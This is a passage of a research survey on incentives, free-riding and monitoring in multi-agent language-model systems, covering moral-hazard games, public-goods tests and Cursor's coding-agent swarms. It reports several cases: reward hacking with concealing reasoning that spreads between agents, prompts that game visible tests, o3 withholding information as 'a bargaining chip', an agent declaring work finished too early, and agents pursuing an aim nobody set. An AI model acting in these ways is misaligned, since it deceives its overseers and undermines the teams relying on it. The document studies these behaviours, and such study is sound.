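*Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) tested what happens when an agent that has learned to hack its reward works with agents that haven't. The agent learned this through reinforcement learning on coding tasks, and its written reasoning sometimes concealed or excused the hacking. The hacking could spread to the other agents, affect which agent received which task, and persist through a step that combined or chose between candidate solutions.

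A selection step could fail if one module games the measure it uses. In a hypothetical team, five coders each submit a program, and a selector picks the one with the best score on the visible tests. Four honest programs pass 80 per cent of those tests and 75 per cent of the hidden ones. The fifth prints memorized answers, so it passes all the visible tests but only 20 per cent of the hidden ones. The selector picks the fifth, and the team scores 20 per cent on the hidden tests when any of the other programs would have scored 75. Adding more honest coders wouldn't help unless one of them also passed every visible test. If a router then assigns future tasks to the coder with the best record on visible tests, the dishonest coder gets those as well.

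The experiment shows that a habit one agent learns from its own reward can damage a team. It doesn't show how often agents would learn the habit while training as a team, because the first agent learned it separately.

Scores for individual steps carry a similar risk of exploitation, since there is often no reliable way to check a step before the task is finished. Zhang examined 42 credit-assignment methods in full, and 32 of them try to address this problem. Turn-by-turn scores made ReMA's training collapse, which Zhang, Li and colleagues attributed to this kind of exploitation.

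### How much shared reward is enough

Zhang's survey of agent teams classifies 51 works by type of reward. Of these, 15 combine several types, 10 use a shared reward and 4 use a purely individual one. Zhang treats the choice of weights in combined rewards as an open question.

Some arithmetic shows why there is no general answer. Under the formula in *Stronger-MAS*, an agent's reward is $\alpha$ times the team's score plus its own local score. If an action raises the local score by $g$ and lowers the team's score by $d$, it pays whenever

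$$g > \alpha d.$$

A tester's local score might be the share of its tests that a correct program passes. Easy tests would score 1.00. Demanding tests would score only 0.95 because a few contain mistakes, but they would catch bugs and raise the team's score by 0.03. Easy tests would give a reward 0.02 higher when $\alpha = 1$, but demanding tests would give one 0.01 higher when $\alpha = 2$. In a larger team, where better tests might raise the team's score by only 0.01, $\alpha$ would have to be above 5 for demanding tests to give the higher reward. A larger $\alpha$ also gives more weight to the noise from teammates, which the local score was supposed to avoid.

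The weight on a module's local score matters much less when the module can't raise that score at the team's expense. Wolpert and Tumer showed that difference rewards have this property by construction, and a check for valid formatting nearly has it. A reward for starting subagents doesn't, so Kimi Team removed it before training ended. For a block inside a network, adding the gradient of the final error would fix the problem, but computing that gradient requires backpropagation through all the later blocks, which uses the memory that local training was meant to save.

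Adding a shared reward doesn't help if it has the same flaw as the local one. When the team's score also comes from the visible tests, a program with memorized answers raises both terms, so no value of $\alpha$ discourages memorization. *Stronger-MAS* uses a fixed set of trusted tests for the team's score, but even these fail to catch memorization if the coder can learn the answers.

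## Experiments in which language-model agents bear a private cost

Few of the training experiments so far made a module bear a cost for its own work, so they hardly tested Holmström's explanation of free-riding. Malenfant designed a text game in which helping costs the helper and mainly benefits someone else. The agents are existing language models that read about the payoffs in their prompts, so the game shows how they respond to a stated cost. This may differ from what they would learn if helping reduced their reward during training. The study is a single-author preprint, and its results still need independent replication.

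### The Dialogue Moral Hazard Game

Each of two agents has a case with four options. Every option has a visible value, and one is secretly unsafe. In one example, the first agent's options are worth 13, 8, 6 and 2, and the option worth 13 is unsafe, so the right choice is the one worth 8. Only the agent's partner can find out which option is unsafe, by paying for a query.

Each agent can start by answering an easy question about its own case, such as which option has the lowest value, and earn 0.35. Or it can give up that reward and another 0.10 to learn which option is unsafe in its partner's case. An agent that learns this can then post a warning on an anonymous board. Finally, each agent picks an option in its own case and earns 0.15 if that option is the best safe one. If both agents pick correctly, each earns another 0.50.

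Suppose agents post accurate warnings and follow the ones they receive, and an agent without a warning picks the unsafe option because it has the highest value. An agent's own payoff is then:

| | Partner queries | Partner answers its own question |
|---|---|---|
| Agent queries | 0.55 | −0.10 |
| Agent answers its own question | 0.50 | 0.35 |

If both agents query, neither gains by switching. Neither gains by switching if both answer their own questions either, although they earn less. Querying is the better choice only if the partner is more than 90 per cent likely to query too, so the main obstacle at this price is a lack of trust. At a price of 0.20, the obstacle becomes free-riding, because two agents that query get 0.45 each, but either could get 0.50 by answering its own question instead. Below a price of 0.30, both agents still earn more if they both query than if they both answer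 their own questions.

### The boundary between helping and not helping

To remove the guesswork about partners, Malenfant replaced the partner with a script that always queries and posts a correct warning. The tested agent therefore always gets its own case right, and the team succeeds only if that agent queries. Team success is worth 1 in total, and the tested agent receives a share $\alpha$ of it. If a query costs $k$, the agent's payoffs are

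$$U_{\text{query}} = 0.15 + \alpha - k, \qquad U_{\text{local}} = 0.15 + 0.35.$$

Querying pays when the first is larger, which means

$$\alpha > 0.35 + k.$$

At a price of 0.10, an agent breaks even on a query if its share is 0.45. An agent with a share of 0.40 loses 0.05 by querying, even though the query brings the team 1 and costs 0.45 in total.

Malenfant tested 67 combinations of share and price, with 45 decisions per combination, on five models: OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Nvidia's Nemotron-3 Ultra, Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. The table gives the percentage of decisions in which each model queried.

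| Model | All cases where querying loses | Loses 0.05 | Exact tie | Gains 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.0 | 0.0 | 68.9 | 100.0 |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.7 | 99.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 46.3 | 14.8 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 70.2 | 66.9 | 79.3 | 99.3 |
| Fable 5 | 97.9 | 99.8 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

Three models switched close to the predicted boundary. The share at which they queried half the time differed from the prediction by an average of 0.013 for Sol, 0.024 for Nemotron and 0.030 for Opus. These errors mostly reflect how each model breaks ties, so they don't show that Sol calculates better than Nemotron. Each switch is estimated by interpolating between tested shares, which were 0.05 apart near the boundary. Sol usually queried at an exact tie, which puts its estimated switch just below the boundary, while Nemotron usually didn't, which puts its switch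 just above.

Despite its small error, Opus also showed a strange pattern, helping in only 14.8 per cent of decisions when helping cost it 0.05, but in about 59 per cent when helping cost it more. It still queried about two-thirds of the time when it had no share of the team's reward. In its written explanations, it often gave the partner's safety as the reason. Fable typically acknowledged in its explanations that answering its own question would earn it more, but rejected the gain because taking it would lead the partner to an unsafe choice.

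Mistakes about the payoffs can't explain these choices. When asked which action had the higher payoff, four of the models were always right and Nemotron was right 99.7 per cent of the time. But the prompt showed both payoffs and told the agent to pursue its own payoff, so Sol and Nemotron may have just been following instructions. The prompt also called the hidden option unsafe and asked for a brief "safety-or-format check", which may have encouraged Fable and Opus to help. The models might help less in a game about lost sales.

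### Playing with live partners

Fable was much less helpful when its partner was another copy of itself. It queried 26.7 per cent of the time at a price of 0.10, where none of its teams succeeded, and 5.6 per cent at 0.15. In the scripted test a query was certain to prevent an unsafe choice, but a live partner might ignore the warning or fail to send one back. Fable also followed the required format only about half the time, which would have ruined many attempts anyway. Its 97.9 per cent in the scripted test is therefore a poor guide to how it behaves in a team.

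Sol changed in the opposite direction. It never helped at a loss in the scripted test, but with a live partner and a price of 0.20 it queried 77.8 per cent of the time, although answering its own question would have paid more whatever the partner did. It still queried 70.0 per cent of the time at 0.30, where the pair no longer gains from querying, but only 4.4 per cent at 0.40. So Sol largely kept cooperating as long as cooperation was good for the pair. Its behaviour may have differed between the two settings because the instructions in the scripted test were explicitly to maximize its private payoff.

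Malenfant then enlarged the team to as many as ten copies of one model. Each agent can query only the next agent's case, and the team succeeds only if every agent chooses correctly. In the table, which uses a price of 0.10, the first number is the percentage of agents that queried and the second is the percentage of teams that succeeded.

| Agents | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 4.8 | Muse Spark 1.1 | Nemotron-3 Ultra |
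|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100.0 / 100.0 | 90.0 / 77.8 | 47.8 / 17.8 | 36.7 / 15.6 |
| 3 | 100.0 / 100.0 | 74.1 / 31.1 | 33.3 / 2.2 | 45.9 / 13.3 |
| 5 | 97.3 / 86.7 | 38.2 / 2.2 | 27.1 / 0.0 | 41.3 / 0.0 |
| 10 | 96.0 / 68.9 | 14.7 / 0.0 | 17.6 / 0.0 | 43.8 / 0.0 |

Sol's teams failed more often as they grew, even though nearly every agent kept helping. If ten agents are each independently right 96 per cent of the time, all ten are right about 66 per cent of the time, which is close to the observed 68.9 per cent. Nemotron's agents helped about as often in teams of ten as in pairs, but in teams of ten they almost never all answered correctly at once. Muse's agents helped less in larger teams and also produced more replies with bad formatting.

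Opus's results look most like free-riding that increases with team size. Its replies were always well formatted, and in teams of ten, 85.3 per cent of its agents kept the local reward instead of querying. But each agent still receives 0.50 if the team succeeds, so querying is worthwhile only when the others are very likely to query too. In a team of two, the partner has to be 90 per cent likely to query, and in a team of ten, each of the nine others has to be about 98.8 per cent likely. In teams of three, Opus's agents queried 74.1 per cent of the time, so an agent could expect both of the others to query only about 55 per cent of the time. The results therefore can't show whether Opus's agents were exploiting their teammates or expecting them to fail.

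Putting agents' names on their warnings did not consistently make them more helpful in tests of 13 open-weight models. Human cashiers, by contrast, worked faster when a fast colleague could see them. Among the three models that sometimes succeeded and usually followed the format, teams succeeded 19.3 per cent of the time with anonymous warnings and 8.1 per cent with named ones, but the difference is not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The agents also had no continuing relationship in which they could benefit from a good reputation.

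### Prompts that learned a shortcut

Malenfant also let the models improve their own prompts with GEPA, in which a model reviews records of earlier attempts and their scores, then proposes new instructions without changing its weights. The score was the average payoff across the team, including the local rewards.

Optimizing the prompts raised the success rate of Muse's teams from 22.2 to 100 per cent, while the percentage of agents that queried fell from 51.1 to 0.3. All three of Muse's optimized prompts used the fact that the most valuable option in the standard game is always the unsafe one. The original prompts do not state this rule, but it can be inferred from the scores of many episodes. An agent that knows the rule can skip the query, keep the local reward and pick the second most valuable option.

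The optimizer worked as intended, since two agents that query and succeed average 0.55 each, while two that use the pattern average $0.35 + 0.15 + 0.50 = 1.00$. Opus's three optimized prompts all reached 100 per cent success, but one made every agent query and the other two made almost none query. On the validation cases, the querying prompt scored 0.55 and the other two scored 1.00.

The shortcut failed when Malenfant changed which option was unsafe without changing the prompts. When the unsafe option was no longer tied to visible value, Muse's teams succeeded only 12.5 per cent of the time, and when it was always the least valuable option, they never succeeded. Opus's two shortcut prompts failed in the same way, but its querying prompt still succeeded every time.

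With its original prompt, Muse scored 89.1 and 100 per cent on the two altered versions, but these scores overstate how well it cooperated. If the least valuable option is always unsafe, an agent can succeed without receiving any warning by picking the most valuable one.

Private costs made it attractive for agents to skip the query, but the prompts did not teach them to shirk. Skipping the query harmed nobody in the standard game. A designer who looked only at team success would have seen an improvement and missed that the agents had stopped checking for hazards.

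### Rewarding queries that help

Malenfant's remedy is CREDIT, short for "Counterfactual Replay for Evidence-Driven Information Transfer". It also rewrites prompts, but it trains on sets of four cases that look identical and differ only in which of each agent's two most valuable options is unsafe, so no fixed rule based on visible values can solve all four. CREDIT first improves querying, warning and using warnings separately, then together.

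To decide whether a query helped, CREDIT replays the rest of the game with and without it. The value of a query is

$$V = R(\text{query}) - \max_a R(\text{local action } a),$$

where $R$ is the average score. This resembles a difference reward, but the comparison is with the agent's best alternative. An agent gets credit only if it queries in all four cases and the query improves the score in every one. The credit is the smallest of the four improvements.

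With CREDIT's prompts, every Muse and Opus agent queried, and all their teams succeeded, whichever option was unsafe. The smaller open-weight models did worse. In the standard game, 99.0 per cent of OLMo-7B's agents queried, but only 42.2 per cent of its teams succeeded, because many agents failed to pass on or use what they had learned.

The strict credit rule may not explain much of the result, at least for Opus. Two agents that both query average 0.55. If one skips its query and its partner then chooses wrongly, the average is 0.20, so the query was worth 0.35. If the partner guesses right, the average is 0.775, so the query was worth −0.225. Because the credit depends on the worst case, the query receives zero credit. All three Opus runs ended with zero credit on the validation cases and met the stopping threshold through other parts of the score, such as correct format and use of warnings.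 Opus also already queried 90 per cent of the time before any optimization.

Agents can also learn from CREDIT to query when there is nothing to gain. When the least valuable option was always unsafe, none of Opus's queries improved the score, but every agent still paid for a query. The method requires a game that can be replayed and a designer who knows the hidden facts. The designer of a real team often can't replay the task and doesn't know the hidden facts, and would have to decide in advance which behaviour counts as helping.

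None of these experiments tests whether reinforcement learning with a private cost teaches a model to shirk. Malenfant trained some models, but rewarded them for matching scripted target actions, not for their private payoffs.

### Reasoning models in public-goods games

Other researchers have tested models in public-goods games, which work much like the students' game in Erfurt. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had seven copies of a model play 15 rounds. In each round, every agent received 20 tokens and joined either a group whose members could reward and punish one another or one whose members could not. The game increased each group's contributions by 60 per cent and divided them equally among its members. If all seven agents joined the same group, a contributed token returned 0.23 tokens to the agent that gave it. The prompts explained the rules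 but didn't give the agents a goal.

In the table, a free-rider is an agent that contributed five tokens or fewer.

| Model | Average contribution | Free-riders, per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.71 | 0.00 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.88 | 0.00 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.34 | 0.00 |
| GPT-4o | 13.71 | 0.00 |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 12.57 | 29.52 |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 11.07 | 0.00 |
| o3-mini, low reasoning | 9.28 | 7.24 |
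| o1-preview | 9.24 | 51.43 |
| o1-mini | 5.39 | 69.33 |

Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, contributed less than the other models. People in the experiment that inspired this one contributed 18.3 tokens on average. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that reasoning makes models more likely to free-ride, but when they tested o3-mini at different levels of reasoning effort, its average contribution rose with effort, though at the highest setting more agents also contributed almost nothing. The comparison within o3-mini is cleaner in one respect, because models from different families differ in much besides reasoning.

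Most of the cooperative models chose the group with sanctions but mainly rewarded one another, while people punished more than they rewarded. A punishment cost the sender one token and the recipient three, so agents had a reason to leave punishing to others, as the students in Erfurt did with monitoring.

*Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025) also found that OpenAI's o1 cooperated and punished less than GPT-4o. In groups of four that mixed the two models and played repeatedly, o1 reduced cooperation and the groups earned less. In a team built from different models, one uncooperative member may therefore change how the others behave.

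### Withholding help that costs nothing

Agents sometimes fail to help even when helping is free. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) assigned ten copies of a model tasks that required information held by other agents. Agents could send each other copies of any information they held at no cost. Each agent earned money only for its own completed tasks, but all were prompted to maximize the revenue of the whole system. A simple program that always asked, answered and submitted promptly completed about 204 tasks in 20 rounds.

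Yadav and colleagues automated one side of the exchange at a time to separate unwillingness from incompetence. When the system makes all the requests, the agents mainly have to answer them. When it answers every request, the agents only have to ask for what they need and submit their work. The table shows how many tasks five of the eight models completed, as a percentage of the simple program's total.

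| Model | Normal game | Requests automated | Answers automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79 | 99 | 89 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65 | 91 | 80 |
| o3-mini | 50 | 17 | 92 |
| GPT-5-mini | 39 | 19 | 95 |
| o3 | 17 | 15 | 95 |

There is strong evidence that o3 chose to withhold information. It performed almost perfectly when it didn't have to share information, and 39.3 per cent of its private notes mentioned withholding information or using it as leverage. In one note, it called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip", although nothing in the game required bargaining.

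The evidence of withholding is weaker for o3-mini. It answered 94.6 per cent of requests in the normal game, so its poor result with automated requests may mean that it couldn't keep up with them, but Yadav and colleagues treat the result as direct evidence of withholding.

A bonus of a tenth of a task for each piece shared nearly tripled o3's output, to about half the simple program's total. Spelling out the best policy in the prompt raised o3's output by 83 per cent without changing any payoff, so some of its failure came from how it interpreted its instructions. Telling agents to pursue a common goal evidently doesn't make them adopt it as their own.

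These results also complicate the claim that reasoning causes free-riding. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a reasoning model, shared almost everything, and o3-mini did much better than the more capable o3. General ability and output were almost uncorrelated across the eight models, although eight is too few to rule out a relationship. The particular model and its instructions seem to matter more than whether it reasons.

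### Tests of social loafing

Public-goods games measure whether agents give up tokens, not how hard they work. *The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026) tests for social loafing, which is putting in less effort when working with others, in models that expect to work in a group. The models exchanged no live messages, so no real teammate could help or mislead them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed no loafing at any group size, but GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro became much less accurate at a group size of two.

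Lower accuracy doesn't necessarily mean less effort. The experiment was designed to study social compliance, and a model that defers to a supposed majority can reason at length and still give the wrong answer. Measuring how much each model reasoned before it answered would help distinguish deference from reduced effort.

*The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) studied agents that debate a question and found that their output per head fell sharply as the group grew. It fitted a formula from research on human groups,

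$$R(N) = N^{t-1},$$

where $R$ is the efficiency of each agent in a group of $N$. If $t$ is 1, efficiency doesn't fall at all. If $t$ is 0, the whole group achieves no more than one agent. The estimate was 0.01 on a set of difficult knowledge questions and 0.13 on difficult mathematics problems. By this formula, ten agents do the work of about 1.02 agents on the knowledge questions and 1.35 on the mathematics. Human groups in the three published datasets used for comparison lost much less.

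This loss is almost as severe as in Holmström's example of equal sharing, where total output stayed at 1 however many people joined. But the paper explicitly makes no claim of social loafing, and redundancy can produce the same curve. If ten copies of a model make the same mistakes, nine of them add little, however hard they work. A second formula in the paper models the loss as if the agents' contributions were correlated, with a correlation of 0.85 on the knowledge questions and 0.56 on the mathematics. Greater rewards for effort wouldn't help a redundant group, but using agents that make different mistakes might.

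## Observations of large groups of deployed agents

The experiments with language models so far used at most sixteen agents on short tasks. Cursor, a company that sells a code editor with built-in AI agents, has run about 2,000 agents at once on one project. Wilson Lin, the engineer in charge, described this work in three posts in 2026. The posts are a vendor's account of its own product, and the designs they describe usually differ in several ways at once, so they are better evidence of what went wrong than of why it went wrong.

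### Equal agents and one shared file

The agents had to write a web browser called FastRender from scratch in Rust. Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* describes a first design in which every agent had the same role. Each read a shared file to see what the others were doing, claimed a task and recorded its progress. A lock allowed only one agent at a time to change the file. Some agents held the lock for too long or forgot to release it, and others changed the file without it. Even when the lock worked, twenty agents did only as much work as two or three, because they spent most of their time waiting. Lin's longer account of the same project, *Towards self-driving codebases*, puts the figure at one to three.

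Lin then removed the lock. Any agent could read the file at any time, but an attempt to change it failed if another agent had changed it in the meantime. This was more reliable, but the agents still avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes. No agent took responsibility for a hard problem or for making a whole feature work, and the group stayed busy for long periods without making progress.

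### Planners, workers and a judge

In the next design, a planner laid out the approach, an executor was responsible for completing the plan, and workers did the tasks the executor assigned. After each round, a judge agent decided whether the project needed another. According to Lin, separating these roles solved most of the coordination problems.

But each round had to wait for its slowest worker. Lin therefore combined the planner and the executor into one agent that ran continuously. He also removed the judge, because agents seemed reasonably good at finishing what they were told to do. The combined agent then began to pause at random, do the workers' jobs itself, hand out only a few narrow tasks and declare the project finished too early. Lin thinks it had too many duties. These included the judge's old job of deciding when the work was finished, so the loss of an independent monitor may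 also have contributed.

The final design was a tree. A root planner was responsible for the whole project and wrote no code. It could give part of the project to a subplanner, which could divide its part again. Each worker completed one task on its own copy of the program, without communicating with other workers, then reported its work and any concerns to the planner. *Wilson Lin on FastRender* (Willison, 2026) summarizes an interview in which Lin told the software developer Simon Willison that about 300 agents ran on each machine, with different machines working on different parts of the browser. One group he showed running had nine planners and 111 tasks in progress. The longest run lasted about a week, and people could stop the agents during a run but not redirect them.

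Lin had also added an integrator, an agent that checked and merged every worker's changes. It became a bottleneck because hundreds of workers had to pass their changes through it. At the peak rate of about 1,000 commits (saved sets of changes) an hour, it would have had less than four seconds for each. Lin removed it and let workers merge their own changes.

Requiring every commit to be correct caused a similar problem. A single typing error could hold up the whole system while workers left their own tasks to fix it and got in one another's way. Lin decided to allow small errors and rely on other agents to fix them soon. He reports that the error rate stayed low and steady, but gives no figures. He suggests having an agent regularly take a copy of the program and fix the remaining errors before release.

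### Whether the browser worked

Lin's first post didn't say whether other people could run the browser. Two days later, embedding-shapes (2026) reported in *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence* that the browser's code didn't compile into a working program. An attempted build stopped with 34 errors. The critic went back through 100 commits, found none that compiled cleanly, and noted that recent changes had been added despite failing automatic checks.

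A low, steady error rate can still leave the program unusable. If each of its 1,000 files is free of errors 99.9 per cent of the time, all of them will be free of errors at once only 37 per cent of the time. At their peak rate, Cursor's agents also made a hundred commits in only about six minutes. The criticism therefore doesn't disprove Lin's claim that agents soon fixed one another's errors, but Cursor had published no working version to support that claim.

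Cursor then added build instructions, and Willison got the browser running on 19 January (Willison 2026, *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*). It displayed Google's home page and his own site mostly correctly, with some obvious glitches. A Cursor engineer said they "wouldn't download it and delete Chrome today" (Goldman 2026, *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI*), and Lin told Willison that Cursor never intended the browser for everyday use.

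The "from scratch" claim also needs qualification. Buntz (2026), in *Cursor is using AI to build the next Cursor*, reports that the code relied on parts of Servo, an existing browser engine, and an existing page-layout library. Lin says he hadn't told the agents which libraries to avoid. Gregory Terzian, a Servo maintainer, called the code "a tangle of spaghetti" and thought its design could never support a real browser engine.

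Cursor's browser project had no comparison group, but its critic, embedding-shapes, later supplied a rough one. *4 posts tagged “browser-challenge”* (Willison, 2026) describes how embedding-shapes spent three days directing a single agent, which wrote a simpler browser in 20,000 lines. Cursor's agents wrote more than a million lines. The two browsers don't do the same things, and a person guided the single agent, but the comparison shows that the amount of code is a poor measure of a large team's value.

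### Rebuilding SQLite

Later in 2026, Cursor compared its old design with a new one on a task that was easier to grade. The agents had to rebuild SQLite, a widely used database program, from its 835-page manual, without access to the original code or the internet. Lin reports in *Agent swarms and the new model economics* that Cursor graded the results on millions of database queries with known answers, without telling the agents that the test existed.

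The contrast was greatest when xAI's Grok 4.5 played every role. A merge conflict occurs when two agents change the same part of a file and the software can't combine their changes.

| Grok 4.5 in every role | Old design | New design |
|---|---|---|
| Commits in the first two hours | 68,000 | about 1,000 |
| Merge conflicts | over 70,000 in under two hours | under 1,000 in four hours |
| Conflicts in the most contested file | 7,771 | 47 |
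| Separate packages of code | 54 | 9 |

The old run was getting worse when Cursor stopped it. By then, 1,173 agents had changed its most contested file, and three of its packages did overlapping work. The new run passed 80 per cent of the test after four hours.

These totals exaggerate the improvement because much of the fall in conflicts came from making far fewer commits. The old run had slightly more than one conflict per commit. If the new run continued at its early pace, it made about 2,000 commits in four hours and could have had as many as one conflict for every two commits.

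The old design also did worst with Grok. Across the four combinations of models that Cursor graded, the old runs passed between 11 and 77 per cent of the test by the four-hour limit, while the new runs passed between 73 and 85 per cent. All the new runs eventually passed the whole test. The old design also did so with Anthropic's Fable 5 as planner and Cursor's Composer 2.5 as worker, but its database engine took 64,305 lines of code, compared with 9,908 in the new design.

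Cursor made many changes between the two designs, so the results don't show which ones mattered. Planners now had to make design decisions themselves and record them in shared documents. A separate agent resolved merge conflicts, because workers tended either to overwrite the other agent's change or to abandon their own. This differs from Lin's first account, in which workers could handle conflicts without an integrator. The new agent has a narrower role than the integrator, since it acts only when changes conflict.

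Another change dealt with files that had grown too large. Each agent added only a little code, and none was responsible for keeping a file small, although large files slowed all of them down. This is a familiar problem in economics, a shared resource that nobody has a reason to look after. The agents worked to finish tasks rather than to earn pay, and none of their tasks included splitting up a large file. In the new design, a worker could flag a large file, and an outside agent would then divide it.

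Agents also kept a shared notebook, which every new agent read when it started. Lin suggests training models to write better notes for their successors. This would require a reward that depends on how well the successors do, not only on the writer's own success.

### Reviewers with different views

Cursor tried several kinds of reviewer. One saw everything a worker had written during the task, another saw only the finished work, and a third saw only the program as a whole. Some ran on different models. No single approach caught every error, but Lin found that reviewers with different weaknesses worked well together.

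Suppose each of three reviewers misses 20 per cent of errors. If their misses are independent, only 0.8 per cent of errors get past all three. If they all miss the same errors, 20 per cent still get through, and the second and third reviewers are redundant. The same redundancy limited the debating agents in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, so giving reviewers different information may be more useful than adding copies of the same reviewer.

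Lin suspects that reviewing did much to maintain the quality of the new runs, and says it cost far less than the work under review. He doesn't report how many errors the reviewers caught or how much the reviewing cost, and Cursor didn't publish a run without reviewers.

### What planners and workers cost

Workers used at least 69 per cent of the tokens in every run and over 90 per cent in most. Their share of the cost varied much more, because models differ in price. In the table, the planner's cost is the total minus the workers' cost. For the second row, Lin says only that the Fable planner cost slightly less than the Opus one.

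| Planner | Workers | Planner's cost | Workers' cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Composer 2.5 | $928 | $411 | $1,339 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Composer 2.5 | under $928 | over $1,306 | $2,234 |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | $1,192 | $9,373 | $10,565 |

The planner accounted for 69 per cent of the cost in the first run and 11 per cent in the last. The Fable planner used fewer tokens than the Opus planner, but its workers used several times as many, and the whole run cost more. A designer who compared only the planners' costs would have chosen the planner whose run cost more overall. But Cursor seems to have run each combination only once, so the difference between the two planners could be partly due to chance.

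The total for Fable comes from The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding*, which reproduces Cursor's chart. The article's text gives $10,565 as the highest cost, but the chart also shows a $20,057 run that used only Fable 5. Both figures are right, because Lin left that run and a similar Opus-only run out of the main comparison. Cursor graded those two runs informally.

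The workers cost $9,373 in the GPT-5.5 run and $411 in the Opus run, a 23-fold difference. The Decoder attributes this almost entirely to the price of the worker models, but by its own figures the GPT-5.5 run also used roughly 6 times as many tokens (14.7 billion against 2.6 billion), which leaves a factor of about 4 for price. Cursor has an interest in the result, since it sells Composer 2.5, the cheap worker model in the two mixed teams.

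### Sixteen agents and a C compiler

A team of equal agents with locks can succeed, though Cursor's failed. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes a project at Anthropic in which sixteen copies of Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a C compiler. The team had no orchestrator. An agent claimed a task by adding a small file to a shared folder, and if two agents claimed the same task, the software made the second choose another. The agents wrote 100,000 lines of code in two weeks for just under $20,000. Their compiler could build the Linux operating system and passed 99 per cent of the tests in most compiler test suites.

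Each lock covered one task, so agents didn't all have to wait for the same file. The test suites also supplied hundreds of separate problems. Each agent could pick a failing test, and the result showed whether it had solved the problem.

This arrangement stopped working when the agents tried to compile the Linux kernel. All sixteen ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's fixes, so the team achieved no more than one agent would have. The kernel was a joint output that either worked or didn't, so the agents could not use its failure to divide the work.

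Carlini divided the debugging work among the agents by using GCC, an established C compiler, as a reference. GCC compiled most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, and the agents' compiler compiled the rest. If the kernel worked, the bug wasn't in the files the agents' compiler had handled. If it failed, moving some of those files to GCC narrowed the search. Agents could then fix different bugs in different files. Like a difference reward, this method can miss problems that arise only from a combination of parts. Some pairs of files failed only when the agents' compiler handled both, and Carlini needed a further method to find them. The approach also requires a finished version of the product to use as a reference, which few projects have.

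Carlini spent most of his effort on the tests and the rest of the agents' environment, because agents given a faulty test would solve the wrong problem. Towards the end, new features often broke old ones, and he had to add stricter checks. The compiler's programs also ran slower than those GCC produced with all of GCC's optimizations turned off.

Another Anthropic report describes a web research system with a lead agent and several subagents. In Anthropic's internal test, the system did 90.2 per cent better than a single agent. But on BrowseComp, which tests the ability to find obscure facts, the number of tokens used explained 80 per cent of the variation in performance. As with Zarov and colleagues' teams, much of the gain may come from doing more work, whether or not several agents share it.

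### Explaining the small, safe changes

Shirking is the least likely explanation for the behaviour of Cursor's equal agents. Nobody had trained them together on a shared reward, and Lin mentions no burden that an agent could avoid by choosing an easy task. Their weights didn't change, so unlike the lazy agents in the training experiments, they couldn't learn from repeated attempts that idleness was rewarded.

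The remedy also differs from Alchian and Demsetz's monitor. In Cursor's final design, defined roles were enough to remove most of the problem, even though the root planner didn't know which agent picked up a task and there was no pay to adjust. Among people, a defined role can also reduce shirking by making it clear who failed, but only if failure has consequences for that person.

Many of the failures, such as the 68,000 commits in the old SQLite run, involved too much activity rather than shirking. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a more serious failure, in which hundreds of agents cooperated towards an aim that nobody had set.

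A more plausible explanation, and part of Lin's own, is that agents make small changes to avoid conflicts. Suppose a program has 1,000 files and, while one agent works, each of the other nineteen changes five files at random. An agent that changes two files has an 83 per cent chance of avoiding all the others' changes, but an agent that changes forty has only a 2 per cent chance. A large change would therefore probably conflict with another agent's and might be lost. Until someone coordinates the large changes, small ones may be best for the team as well.

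Habits from training could produce the same behaviour. In the SQLite project, Lin noticed that agents wouldn't touch the core of the program even when it needed to change. He thinks they had learned this from working on existing programs under human supervision, where caution is usually sensible. Cursor explicitly allowed them to break things if they left a comment explaining why. Lin also found that Opus 4.5 tended to stop early and take shortcuts, while GPT-5.2 kept working longer. A difference between models under similar conditions suggests that training plays some part, but Lin didn't test whether these agents were equally cautious when working alone.

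The instructions may not have asked any agent to take on the hard parts, and agents that follow vague instructions cautiously can look as though they are avoiding work. Lin deliberately left the first group to organize itself and later concluded that the prompts mattered more than the choice of model or how the system was organized. Planners asked to "generate many tasks" produced only a few, but their plans were much more ambitious when he asked for 20 to 100.

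*Aligning AI Teams* (2026), which studies teams whose members were each trained to behave well, also links poor results to unclear responsibility. It concludes that giving one agent authority over the outcome can prevent responsibility from becoming diffuse. It examines harmful conduct rather than low effort, so it supports Cursor's remedy only by analogy.

Carlini's project gives some reason to think that Cursor's agents made only small changes because of unclear instructions rather than conflict. His agents also had equal status and frequent merge conflicts, but they made steady progress as long as the tests gave each of them a definite problem to solve. However, they ran on a newer model, and he used fewer agents than most of Cursor's runs did. A better test would give Cursor's original group a list of hard tasks to claim and leave everything else unchanged. If the agents still made only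 small changes, unclear instructions couldn't be the main cause.

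## What monitoring costs as the number of modules grows

Nobody could read everything that Cursor's 2,000 agents wrote. Large firms face the same problem and solve it by having supervisors watch the workers and more senior supervisors watch those supervisors.

### Supervisors in layers

Suppose each supervisor can watch ten modules or ten other supervisors. A million modules then need 100,000 supervisors, who need 10,000 supervisors of their own, and so on up to a single one at the top. The six layers contain 111,111 supervisors, about 11 per cent of the number of modules. That share hardly changes with size, since a hundred modules need 11 supervisors. If only the number of supervisors mattered, monitoring would never limit the size of a team.

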